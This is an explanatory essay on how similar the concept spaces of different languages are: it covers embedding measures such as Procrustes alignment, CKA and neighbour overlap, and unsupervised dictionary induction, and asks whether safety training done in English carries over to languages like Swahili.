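# How similar concept spaces are across languages, and whether safety training in English carries over

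## What a concept space is, and the argument to be tested

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. To do this, it turns words and sentences into lists of numbers, and researchers treat each list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. The closer two points are, the more similar their meanings. The model's concept space is the whole arrangement of meanings as points and directions.

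Since 2013 researchers have asked how similar the spaces of different languages are. The question now matters in practice because one model serves speakers of many languages. According to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Google's Gemini was trained on 140 languages and Alibaba's Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects. Yet Yong, Ermis and colleagues point out in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) that most of the data used to teach models to decline harmful requests centres on English or Chinese. If a meaning has the same position in every language's space, safety training in English might carry over to Swahili or Quechua without being repeated.

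### From neighbouring words to points in a space

Linguists noticed in the 1950s that words with similar meanings turn up in similar surroundings. In a 2025 draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with *ongchoi*, a borrowing from Cantonese. A reader who has never met the word learns that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic, that it goes well over rice and that its leaves suit salty sauces. The same reader has seen spinach and chard in that company before, and guesses that ongchoi is a leafy green. (It is water spinach.)

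A computer can make the same guess by counting. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and *computer* appears near it twice. For *digital* the two counts are 5 and 1,670, and for *information* they are 5 and 3,325. Each row of counts is a vector, which is just a list of numbers, and the usual measure of similarity between two vectors v and w is the cosine of the angle between them:

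cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

Here v · w means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |v| is the length of v. The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. When *pie*, *data* and *computer* are the only context words, *information* has a cosine of 0.996 with *digital* and 0.018 with *cherry*.

Count vectors are unwieldy, with tens of thousands of entries that are mostly zero. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, introduced a much cheaper way to learn short, dense ones, which became the software package word2vec. In the version that Jurafsky and Martin explain, the program starts by giving every word a random vector, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, and then reads through a large body of text. On reaching "tablespoon of apricot jam" it moves the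 vector for *apricot* a little closer to the one for *jam*, and a little further from those of a few words it picks at random, such as *matrix* and *Tolstoy*. (Strictly, each word has two vectors, one for its role as the target and one for its role as a neighbour.) The size of each move depends on how wrong the program's current estimate is, and the estimate that word c appears near word w is

P(c near w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−c·w))

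The text itself provides the right answers, so nobody has to supply definitions or labels. The resulting vectors are the words' *embeddings*.

The vectors enter that formula only through the products c · w. Applying the same rotation to every vector in the space would leave those products, and therefore the estimates, unchanged. So training doesn't favor any orientation, and two runs with different random starts can reach the same pattern of distances in entirely different coordinates. The shape of a space is thus distinct from its coordinates, and the argument below needs both.

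The shape of a concept space reflects how people write, but it also depends on choices that have nothing to do with the language, such as how many surrounding words the program uses as context. With two words on each side, the nearest neighbours of *Hogwarts*, the school in the Harry Potter books, are other fictional schools. With five, they are *Dumbledore* and *Malfoy*, characters from the same books.

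### Hidden states

A fixed vector for each word gives *bank* the same list of numbers whether it means the edge of a pond or a place that makes loans. Modern language models avoid this problem with a design called the transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as building up a word's meaning in context layer by layer. Their example is the word *it* in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". The model begins with a fixed vector for *it*. Each layer computes a new vector by mixing in information from earlier words, giving more weight to the relevant ones, here *chicken* and *road*. A model may have from a dozen to around a hundred layers.

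A *hidden state* is the model's vector for a piece of text at a given layer. Because such a model processes text from left to right, the hidden state at the last word can contain information from everything before it. Researchers often use that vector, or an average over all the words, to represent a whole sentence. Requests, like words, therefore have positions in the concept space, including "How do I treat a burn?" and the same question in Swahili.

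### Concepts, and maps between spaces

A "concept" here is whatever words for the same thing have in common, such as *dog*, Spanish *perro* and Swahili *mbwa*. A model may represent it as a point, with the three words close together, or as a direction. Mikolov, Le and Sutskever (2013), in *Exploiting Similarities among Languages for Machine Translation*, note that the step from *Paris* to *France* is similar to the step from *Rome* to *Italy*, so one direction represents the relation between a capital and its country. A direction can also represent a property that comes in degrees, such as danger.

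The same paper is an early source for the idea that languages arrange their concepts alike. It plots the numbers one to five and several animals in the English and Spanish spaces, and the two patterns look much the same. Mikolov and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions and rotated the plots by hand to highlight the similarity, so the plots illustrate the idea but do little to test it. They explained the similarity by saying that all common languages share concepts grounded in the real world, such as that a cat is smaller than a dog.

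If the patterns match, a simple rule should carry one space onto the other. The rule they proposed is a *linear map*, which makes each coordinate of the new vector by adding up the old coordinates with fixed weights. Such a map can rotate, reflect, stretch or slant a space, but it keeps straight lines straight and leaves the origin in place. Given some word pairs with known translations, where x is the vector of the English word and z that of the Spanish one, the computer looks for the table of weights W that minimizes the total of |Wx − z|². It then applies W to words it has no translation for. In two dimensions, two pairs are enough to determine the map, provided the vectors of the two English words don't lie on one line through the origin. The pairs for *one* and *four* therefore also determine where the map sends *two*, *three* and *five*, which land near *dos*, *tres* and *cinco* only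 if the two patterns match.

*Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020) sets out the argument that if embeddings reflect a way of organising concepts that is more or less independent of language, then the spaces of different languages should be near-isomorphic, meaning nearly identical in internal structure.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers train a language model in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next word across billions of words of text, mostly from the web. After each wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make the correct word more likely. The concept space forms during pretraining.

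After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not necessarily follow instructions. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain gravity to a six-year-old. Developers therefore follow pretraining with *instruction tuning*, which trains the model on instructions paired with good responses. Some of these responses are refusals, such as a reply to a question about how to get someone's social security number that says this is illegal and offers no help.

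In *preference training*, each example has two candidate responses, one of which human raters or another model have marked as better. In one example, a parent going to the cinema asks the chatbot to impersonate them in a chat with their daughter, who is home alone. In the chosen response, the chatbot declines and suggests a babysitter, while in the rejected one it asks for the girl's name. The training raises the probability of responses like the chosen one and lowers the probability of those like the rejected one. *Safety training* covers the parts of both stages that teach a model to decline harmful requests and answer other requests acceptably.

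A model uses the same weights for every language, so training it on English examples also changes the network that answers in Swahili. Safety training in English could therefore carry over in principle, but it may not change the parts of the network that matter for a Swahili request.

The worry is greatest for *low-resource* languages, a term with no agreed definition. In *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, Nigatu and colleagues (2024) read 150 papers that use the term and found four interacting considerations behind it: social and political conditions, human and digital resources, the supply of data and language tools, and how much say speakers have in what gets built. A language can have many speakers and still be low-resource, as Quechua does with its millions. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) adds that a language can stop being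 low-resourced, since the causes lie outside the language itself. Here the term means a language with little digital text or few language tools, however many people speak it. Yong and colleagues place Swahili in this group.

### The argument

The case for relying on English safety training can now be set out in four premises.

1. The concept spaces of different languages have nearly the same shape.
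2. A multilingual model stores them in shared coordinates, so that a given direction means the same thing whichever language the text is in.
3. Safety training acts through the shared part.
4. What counts as harmful or right is the same across cultures.

Conclusion: safety training in English works everywhere.

Each premise can be true to a greater or lesser degree, and a weakness in any of them weakens the conclusion. If one is false, the argument no longer supports the conclusion, though the conclusion might still be true for some languages for another reason, such as developers adding training examples in those languages.

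An everyday request helps show how one premise can hold without the others. A mother asks a chatbot whether she can give her four-year-old son, who has had a fever since yesterday, the malaria tablets left over from his sister's illness. She may write in English or in Swahili, where the message could begin *Mwanangu ana homa tangu jana*. Suppose the model has learned from English examples not to approve leftover tablets, to ask about signs of danger and to send the family to a clinic for a test.

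The trouble could start with the word *homa*, usually translated as "fever". *Recognition, Perceptions and Treatment Practices for Severe Malaria in Rural Tanzania* describes a community where people used it interchangeably with "malaria". In *Care-seeking patterns for fatal malaria in Tanzania*, households divided the signs of what doctors call malaria among three illnesses: *homa*, which they did not consider life-threatening; *malaria*, which some of them considered life-threatening; and *degedege*, with a stiff body and rolling eyes, which they did consider life-threatening. Most parents interviewed in depth for *'He usually has what we call normal fevers'*, an ethnography of child growth in rural southeastern Tanzania, believed that a child whose fevers were usually of the ordinary kind was growing well. If a model learned its Swahili from writers with these habits, it could place *homa*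 far from danger and the English phrase "fever in a small child, possibly malaria" close to it. No rotation would then align the two patterns, and premise 1 would fail. The rest of the argument could still hold. The model could use a single direction for danger in both languages, training could have attached its caution to that direction, and parents everywhere could agree that a child in danger belongs in a clinic. But the model would still represent the Swahili message as low in danger, and the chatbot might approve the tablets.

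Suppose that the Swahili words for illness form exactly the same pattern as the English ones, but along different directions. Two copies of a city map, one with north at the top and the other with east, show the same streets, but "go towards the top" leads to different places on each. Training has tied the model's caution to danger itself rather than to any particular English wording, as premise 3 requires. But it has done so along the direction that represents danger in English, and the danger in the Swahili message is represented along another. A rotation would fix the mismatch, but nothing in the model performs it. In this case premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails.

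A failure of premise 3 is harder to spot, because the model can understand the Swahili message and even translate it on request. If all the training examples are in English, the rules "decline when the request is dangerous" and "decline when the request is dangerous and in English" fit them equally well. Which rule the model learns then depends on the inner workings of the network and the training procedure.

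Premise 4 is about people, so changing the model cannot make it true. Yong and colleagues observe that content which is harmless in one culture may be deeply offensive in another. For example, "banana" can be an insult in South-East Asia for a person of Asian descent who seems to have given up their own culture for Western ways. This example also partly concerns premise 1, because the word has gained a new meaning as well as becoming offensive. The feverish child gives a clearer example of premise 4 failing. Suppose the raters who compared English responses preferred those that told the mother to decide for herself at once over those that told her to talk to the child's grandparents first. In a community where elders make such decisions, people might prefer the opposite. The model reads the Swahili message correctly, recognises the danger and gives the response its training favoured. The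 more completely the first three premises hold, the more closely that response matches the English-speaking raters' judgement.

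## What isomorphism means and how it is measured

According to premise 1, the concept spaces of different languages have nearly the same shape. Researchers usually call such spaces approximately *isomorphic*, using the word more loosely than mathematicians do. Marchisio, Verma and colleagues (2022) note in *IsoVec* that in mathematics two objects are isomorphic only if there is an invertible correspondence between them. People who study language use the word to mean "geometrically similar", and will say that one space is more isomorphic to English than another is. Whether premise 1 is true therefore depends on which kind of similarity one means and how one measures it.

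### Kinds of exact sameness

An *isometry* is a one-to-one matching between the points of two spaces that preserves every distance. If researchers first shift each space so that its average lies at the origin, the only isometries to consider are orthogonal maps, which are rotations and reflections. An orthogonal map is a matrix W with WᵀW = I, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

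When some translations are known, fitting Mikolov and colleagues' linear map with W required to be orthogonal gives the best orthogonal map. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. Each row of a table X holds the vector of a known word, and the same row of a table Y holds the vector of its translation. A standard procedure called the singular value decomposition splits YᵀX into an orthogonal map, a stretch and another orthogonal map, written UΣVᵀ. Dropping the stretch and transposing the result gives W = VUᵀ, the orthogonal map that brings XW as close as possible to Y.

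Sameness up to a general linear map is a weaker condition, because such a map can also stretch and slant the space. With enough dimensions, the condition can hold even between unrelated sets of words. Take 300 English words with 300-dimensional embeddings, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. A linear map can carry them exactly onto the vectors of any 300 Spanish words, including wrong translations. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, prove that a similarity score that ignores invertible linear maps can't distinguish between representations with at least as many dimensions as data points. They also argue that stretching destroys real information, since networks trained from different random starts tend to agree on which directions vary most. They therefore recommend scores that ignore only rotations, reflections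 and overall size.

We can also ignore the distances and keep only the neighbours. Drawing a dot for each word and a line from it to its nearest neighbour gives a *graph*. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one turns it into the other.

Being *isospectral* is an even weaker property. Every graph has a table called its Laplacian, which lists how many lines meet at each dot and which dots they join. The table's eigenvalues are a set of numbers, computed from it, that summarize the graph's overall structure. Three words in a row, with the middle one joined to both others, have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3, while three words joined in a triangle have 0, 3 and 3. Graphs with the same eigenvalues are isospectral. All isomorphic graphs are isospectral, but so are some graphs that are not isomorphic.

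### Exact isomorphism fails

In *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction*, Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić (2018) checked whether real neighbour graphs match. They first compared English and German, two closely related languages, using embeddings trained on Wikipedia with the same settings. The graph of the ten most frequent English words did not match the graph of their German translations. These words are a hard test because German has several words for *the* (*der*, *die* and *das*). But the graphs for the ten most frequent nouns didn't match either, although embeddings are particularly good at capturing how nouns relate. The researchers then compared ten random samples of frequent English nouns with their Spanish translations, and the graphs were isomorphic in only one sample.

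So exact isomorphism is false, even for frequent nouns in similar languages. This weakens premise 1 less than it might seem to, because the test is all or nothing. If *horse* is slightly closer to *dog* than to *cow* in one language but slightly closer to *cow* in the other, one line moves and the graphs may no longer match. In the same paper, a program that relied on the two spaces having similar shapes still found a correct Spanish translation for about 82% of its test words. It is more useful to measure how far two spaces are from having the same shape, which researchers do in several ways.

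### Measures for word spaces

*Relational similarity* is the simplest. Take a list of words with known translations and compute the cosine between every two words in the first language. Do the same for their translations, and correlate the two lists of cosines. If *dog* is close to *cat* and far from *car*, the same should hold for *perro*, *gato* and *coche*. The usual (Pearson) correlation of lists a and b, with averages ā and b̄, is

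r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)² )

and it equals 1 when the lists rise and fall together perfectly. It stays at 1 if all the cosines in one language are, say, half those in the other plus 0.3, so a perfect score does not guarantee equal distances. Vulić and colleagues describe a version that sorts each list by size before correlating them. Sorting removes the information about which cosine belongs to which pair of words. The sorted version can therefore do without a dictionary, but it compares only how many pairs of words are close and how many are distant.

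*Eigenvector similarity*, which Søgaard and colleagues introduced after their graph check, measures how far two neighbour graphs are from being isospectral. With the eigenvalues of the two Laplacians in descending order, λ₁, λ₂, … and μ₁, μ₂, …, the measure is

Δ = (λ₁ − μ₁)² + (λ₂ − μ₂)² + … + (λₖ − μₖ)²

To find k, we count how many of each graph's largest eigenvalues are needed to reach 90% of the sum of all its eigenvalues, then take the smaller count. The name "eigenvector similarity" is misleading because the formula uses eigenvalues, not eigenvectors, and a higher value means less similarity. Søgaard and colleagues obtained 2.07 for English and Spanish, and 7.33 for English and Finnish. The measure ignores the distances between words and which word each node represents, and even Δ = 0 does not prove that the graphs match.

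The *Gromov-Hausdorff distance* goes back to the points themselves. Lay one space over the other. For every point in either space, measure the distance to the nearest point of the other, and keep the largest of these distances:

H(X, Y) = max( maxₓ minᵧ d(x, y), maxᵧ minₓ d(x, y) )

We then rotate and reflect the spaces until this worst case is as small as possible. The smallest value is the Gromov-Hausdorff distance, which is zero when one space fits exactly over the other. Because it is a worst case, a single stray word can determine it. It also doesn't depend on which word each point represents, since each point only needs some point nearby in the other space.

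Computing the exact value is not feasible for large vocabularies. Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, estimate a lower bound from the 5,000 most frequent words of each language. A high estimate therefore shows that the spaces fit badly, but a low one doesn't show that they fit well. The estimates were 0.17 for English and French, 0.18 for Russian and Ukrainian, 0.50 for English and Hindi, and 0.92 for English and Korean. Patra and colleagues conclude that the fit gets worse as languages become more distantly related. Swedish is an exception. It is much more closely related to English than Russian is, but its estimate with English is slightly higher, at 0.46 compared with 0.44.

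Vulić and colleagues warn that absolute scores for different language pairs are not directly comparable, and they use the measures only to track how one pair's scores change as the training changes.

Patra and colleagues found that the greater their estimated distance between two spaces, the less accurate the dictionary a program could build without translations. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.87, compared with 0.61 for eigenvector similarity. Marchisio and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they changed the spaces instead of just comparing them. They trained Bengali, Ukrainian and Tamil embeddings in the usual way, but added a penalty for differing in shape from a fixed English space. When the penalty used sorted cosines and no dictionary, the share of test words whose nearest English match was correct rose from 13.2% to 14.2% for Bengali and from 12.6% to 14.0% for Ukrainian.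 A penalty based on eigenvector similarity helped less, with gains of 0.2 points for Bengali and 0.8 for Ukrainian. The Tamil results varied too much between runs to support a conclusion. Making the shapes more similar therefore seems to help, though these gains are small.

### Centered kernel alignment

For the hidden states of language models, the most common measure is *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced to the study of neural networks. Take n sentences and their translations. Put the hidden states of the sentences into the rows of X and those of the translations into the rows of Y, and subtract the average from each column. Then

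CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ means squaring every entry of a table, adding up the squares and taking the square root. The formula hides a simple idea. In each language, make a table of the dot products between all pairs of sentences, which records how similar each sentence is to every other. CKA treats these two tables as two long vectors, and it is the cosine of the angle between them, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either space or changing its overall size makes no difference.

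CKA gives most weight to the directions in which the sentences vary most, so agreement on a few broad distinctions can produce a high score. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be for images and their captions. Agreement between a vision model and a language model was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured by CKA. It was only 51–58% when measured by correlating the ranks of all the pairwise distances, a method much like relational similarity.

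*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) raises a different objection, that CKA scores rise with model size. The hypothesis, proposed in 2024, is that models converge on a common representation of reality as they improve, whatever data they learned from. If larger models score higher for reasons unrelated to meaning, the evidence for convergence is weaker than it looks.

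Part of the problem is width, the number d of dimensions in a hidden state. Even if X and Y are pure noise, each coordinate of X will have a small accidental correlation with each coordinate of Y. CKA squares these d × d correlations before adding them, so they can't cancel out. Two unrelated representations therefore score roughly d/n when n is much larger than d, and the score rises with d. Depth also inflates the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest result. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers, so the highest score that arises by chance is likely to be higher than it would be with 100 pairs.

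As a remedy, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the pairing many times, so that each item has a random partner, and compute the score for each shuffle. Let τ be the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is then

max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 )

where s is the original score. If s is the maximum over all pairs of layers, τ comes from the maxima of the shuffled data. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 images and captions. Before calibration, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the ability of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45.

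That result may reflect the calibration as much as the models. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that the layers with the highest accidental score need not be the ones with the highest real score. If one layer spreads its information over more directions as models grow, τ rises and can hide a real trend elsewhere in the network. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibrating the maximum turned a trend of 0.68 with model size into −0.85. When they fixed the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence is still an open question. They also prove that CKA can come close to zero even when two spaces agree on the order of all distances, from the closest pair to the most distant, and differ only in how strongly one of them compresses the larger distances.

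The argument about noise applies to sentences as well as images. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) compares small language models, each trained on a single language, and reports a shuffled score next to every real one. At the middle layer, English and Uzbek score 0.80, and English and Amharic score 0.81. The shuffled scores are 0.25 and 0.41, so much more of the Amharic result could be accidental.

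### Measures based on neighbours

*Mutual nearest neighbours* is a score that counts shared neighbours. For each sentence i, find its k closest sentences in language A, a set written A(i), and the k closest sentences to its translation in language B, written B(i). The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

average over i of |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

Two unrelated spaces with n sentences score about k/(n − 1), regardless of the model's width. In Gröger and colleagues' data, the correlation between this score and the language model's ability stayed near 0.85 after calibration.

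A weakness of the score is that it depends on the size of the sample. Koepke and colleagues took images with captions and looked for the ten nearest neighbours of each. The overlap between the vision model and the language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small sample, a photograph of a car may have only one other car to match, so both models find it. In a huge sample, the vision model finds a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. When the researchers set the number of neighbours, k, to 1% of the sample, the overlap stayed about the same as the sample grew.

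Researchers disagree over how to interpret this collapse. Koepke and colleagues take it as evidence that vision and language models agree on coarse categories but not on fine detail. In support, they note that pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the same large samples. Shi and colleagues reply that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because keeping k at ten while the sample grows means comparing the models at ever shorter distances. These views are compatible. k and n together determine the level of detail at which the score measures agreement, so a score reported without both numbers means little.

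The level of detail in the comparison matters for the argument about safety training. With a thousand sentences on all sorts of subjects, a high overlap between English and Swahili might show only that medical sentences are separate from sentences about football in both languages. It would not show that a message about a child's *homa* (fever) is as close to the concept of danger as its English translation.

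*Information imbalance* avoids the choice of k. *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) proposed it as a way to compare any two measures of distance. For each sentence i, find its single nearest neighbour j in language A. Then, starting from the translation of i in language B, rank all the other sentences by distance and look up the rank of j's translation, written r(i), where 1 means the nearest. With n sentences,

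Δ(A→B) = (2/n²) · Σ r(i)

If the neighbours always agree, every rank is 1 and the result is 2/n, which is close to zero for a large sample. If the spaces are unrelated, the average rank is about n/2 and the result is about 1, however many sentences there are. For this reason, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues prefer this measure to mutual nearest neighbours in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (2026).

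The measure can differ by direction. If language A separates sentences that language B places close together, neighbours in A will also be close in B, but neighbours in B may be far apart in A, so Δ(A→B) is lower than Δ(B→A). Doshi and colleagues report the average of the two in their main results, which hides the difference. The measure also uses only one neighbour per sentence, so it misses any differences in the rest of the neighbourhood. Like every other score described here, it doesn't depend on whether the two languages use the same coordinates, so it provides no evidence for or against premise 2.

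### A perfect fit with a wrong dictionary

Suppose that two languages have three words each, in two dimensions.

| Word | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| car | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

All the vectors have length 1, so the cosines are dot products. In language A, the cosine is 0.8 for dog and cat, 0 for dog and car, and 0.6 for cat and car. In language B, the same three cosines are 0.6, 0 and 0.8. The correlation between the two lists is about 0.88, so the spaces look similar but not identical. When each word is matched to its correct translation, the best orthogonal map rotates B by about 5 degrees and leaves a small error.

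Exchanging the two coordinates of every vector in language B reflects the space across the diagonal. Cat moves from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6), its position in language A. Dog moves to (0, 1) and car to (1, 0). The two spaces now coincide, but dog in one language lies on car in the other.

Measures that use no dictionary can't reveal the mistake. The sorted cosines are 0, 0.6 and 0.8 in both languages, so their correlation is 1. The Gromov-Hausdorff distance and the eigenvector measure are both zero. Measures that do use a dictionary give a better score to the wrong one:

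| Measure | Dog matched to dog | Dog matched to car |
|---|---|---|
| Relational similarity, pair by pair | 0.88 | 1 |
| CKA | 0.95 | 1 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Information imbalance (lower is better) | 0.89 | 0.67, the lowest possible with three words |

An exact mirror image is unlikely among thousands of words in hundreds of dimensions, because each extra word is another chance to detect a wrong fit. A wrong map that fits almost as well is a more realistic danger. Patra and colleagues built an artificial example with two large clusters, each containing several smaller ones. A program that matched the overall distributions without any known pairs always lined up the large clusters but found the right map only about half the time. In the other runs, it rotated the space the wrong way and mismatched the small clusters.

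The same kind of error occurs with real languages. When the program translated from English to Russian without any known translations, it matched *aunt* to the word for grandmother, *Uruguay* to Argentina and *comedian* to actor. Each wrong word was close in meaning to the right one. A version that had some known translations got all three right.

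## Translating between languages without a dictionary

The program that mistook *aunt* for grandmother, a near miss, had never seen an English word paired with its Russian translation. Between 2013 and 2018, researchers went from needing thousands of such pairs to needing none. Their results are the strongest early evidence for premise 1, because a program without translations can use little except the shapes of the two spaces. The task, called *bilingual dictionary induction*, is usually scored by *precision at 1* (P@1), the share of test words whose nearest match in the other language is a correct translation.

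### From a linear map to a rotation

Mikolov and colleagues still needed a dictionary to fit their linear map. They translated the 5,000 most frequent words of one language with Google Translate, fitted the map to these pairs and tested it on the next 1,000 words. The map's top-ranked translation from English was correct for 33% of test words in Spanish and 27% in Czech. Picking the word with the most similar spelling gave only 13% and 5%. Names and numbers could not have helped much, because the researchers had removed every word with a capital letter and replaced all numbers with a single token.

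With billions of words of news text, the Spanish score rose to 53%. Vietnamese scores were lower, at 10% from English and 24% into English, though the researchers attributed the 10% score partly to the many synonyms in their Vietnamese vocabulary. Only an exact match counted as correct, and many of the wrong answers were close in meaning. For example, *imperio* (empire) was translated as "dictatorship" and *millas* (miles) as "kilometers".

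Their best map from English to Spanish turned vectors of 800 numbers into vectors of 200, so it can't be a rotation. Its success shows that one can compute much of the Spanish arrangement from the English one, but not that the two have the same shape.

Later researchers required the map to be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, did so because an orthogonal map preserves all the distances within a language and because it made their training more stable. Orthogonal maps also translate better. Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018), in *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, compare methods that use the same embeddings and the same 5,000-word dictionary. Mikolov's map scores 34.9% for English to Italian and 35.0% for English to German, while an early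 orthogonal method scores 36.9% and 41.3%.

This is a point in favour of premise 1. A general linear map can imitate any rotation and do much else besides, so it should fit the known pairs at least as well. If it does worse on new words, its extra freedom has probably gone into fitting accidents of the dictionary. (The orthogonal method also gave all vectors the same length, which may explain part of the gain.)

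To see why the Procrustes solution, W = VUᵀ with YᵀX = UΣVᵀ, is the best orthogonal map, write out the squared error. Since W doesn't change lengths,

|XW − Y|² = |X|² + |Y|² − 2 tr(YᵀXW)

where tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. Only the last term depends on W, so the smallest error comes from the largest trace. Replacing YᵀX with UΣVᵀ and moving U to the end, which leaves the trace unchanged, gives tr(ΣVᵀWU). Now VᵀWU is a product of orthogonal maps, so it is orthogonal too and none of its entries can exceed 1. Σ has no negative entries and is zero off the diagonal. The trace is therefore largest when VᵀWU is the identity, which means W = VUᵀ. A computer finds this in one calculation, without any trial and error.

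### Removing the dictionary

The Procrustes formula needs known word pairs, and Conneau and colleagues found a way to produce them from two unrelated collections of text. They first used a program called fastText to make separate embeddings for each language from that language's Wikipedia, and kept the 200,000 most frequent words. Each word's embedding had 300 numbers, and nothing linked the words of one language to those of the other.

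The first guess at a map comes from *adversarial training*, which sets two learning programs against each other. One is a classifier that receives a vector and estimates the probability P that it is a mapped English word rather than, say, an Italian one. With x for English vectors and y for Italian ones, its training minimizes

−average of log P(Wx) − average of log(1 − P(y))

The other program adjusts W to minimize the same expression with the labels swapped:

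−average of log(1 − P(Wx)) − average of log P(y)

The classifier gets better at telling the two languages apart while W changes to make that harder. After each step, a small correction pulls W back towards an orthogonal map. If the two clouds of points had very different shapes, no rotation could make them match, and the classifier would still be able to tell them apart.

The result is only a rough fit, partly because rare words have unreliable vectors. The program therefore refines it using frequent words. It keeps the pairs in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour, treats them as a dictionary and applies the Procrustes formula. Repeating this more than once usually added less than one percentage point.

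Choosing the nearest neighbour raises a problem of its own. In spaces with hundreds of dimensions, some words become *hubs*, the nearest neighbours of a great many others, while other words are nobody's nearest neighbour. Conneau and colleagues correct for this with *cross-domain similarity local scaling*, or CSLS:

CSLS(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here x is the mapped vector of an English word and y is the vector of an Italian one. r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest Italian words, and r(y) is the average cosine between y and its ten nearest mapped English words. Suppose *cat* has a cosine of 0.60 with *gatto*, the correct translation, and 0.62 with a hub. If r is 0.50 for *gatto* and 0.60 for the hub, then *gatto* gets 1.20 − 0.50 = 0.70 and the hub gets 1.24 − 0.60 = 0.64, so the program picks *gatto*. Subtracting r(x) lowers both scores equally, so it matters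 only when the program looks for the best English word for an Italian one. With a known dictionary, CSLS raised the score for English to Esperanto from 22.1% to 29.3%.

Without a dictionary, the researchers also couldn't check translations to decide when to stop training. Instead, they used the average cosine similarity between the 10,000 most frequent words and their predicted translations, which rose and fell with translation accuracy.

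The scores below are P@1 in percent, all with CSLS. Each language had 1,500 test words, and each word had 200,000 candidates, so random guessing would almost never succeed.

| English to | First guess | After refinement | With a 5,000-word dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 75.7 | 81.7 | 81.4 |
| French | 77.8 | 82.3 | 81.1 |
| German | 70.1 | 74.0 | 73.5 |
| Russian | 37.2 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
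| Chinese | 23.4 | 32.5 | 42.7 |
| Esperanto | 18.6 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

For Spanish, French and German, the program did slightly better without a dictionary than with one. Conneau and colleagues suggest this is because refinement can draw on more than 5,000 word pairs. For Russian and Chinese, the program did 8 to 10 points better with a dictionary. The Esperanto test dictionary ignored words' multiple meanings and so marked some good translations as wrong, which means the Esperanto row is not strictly comparable with the others.

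### Starting from a dictionary that is almost entirely wrong

Artetxe and colleagues objected that these conditions were too favourable. Different editions of Wikipedia cover many of the same subjects, and most of the languages were related to English. They ran Conneau's program ten times per language on embeddings from ordinary web pages and news. It got more than 5% of the words right in only three of the ten runs for English and Italian, and in none of the runs for English and Finnish.

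Their own method starts from a table of similarities within each language, M = XXᵀ. Each row lists how similar one word is to every other. If the two spaces had exactly the same shape, the English and Italian tables would contain the same numbers in a different order, and finding that order would give the dictionary. There are too many orders to try, so the program sorts the numbers in each row from largest to smallest. This removes which neighbour each number belongs to, but *two* and Italian *due* should still have similar sorted rows, while *two* and *cane* (dog) should not. The researchers found that the square root of the table worked better in practice than the table itself.

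The resulting dictionary is poor, with only 0.52% of the test words correct for English and Italian. *Self-learning* then improves it by repeatedly finding the best orthogonal map for the current dictionary and using that map to build a new one. The process always settles, but it can settle on a bad solution. To avoid this, the program ignores a random 90% of the similarities at first, so that the dictionary varies more from one round to the next, and ignores fewer as progress stalls. It also uses only the 20,000 most frequent words, looks for translations in both directions and corrects for hubs with CSLS. Without CSLS, accuracy for English and Italian was zero.

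| English to | Conneau's program (successful runs) | Artetxe's method (successful runs) | Best earlier method with 5,000 known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 13.6 (3 of 10) | 48.1 (10 of 10) | 45.3 |
| German | 42.2 (9 of 10) | 48.2 (10 of 10) | 44.1 |
| Spanish | 21.2 (6 of 10) | 37.3 (10 of 10) | 36.6 |
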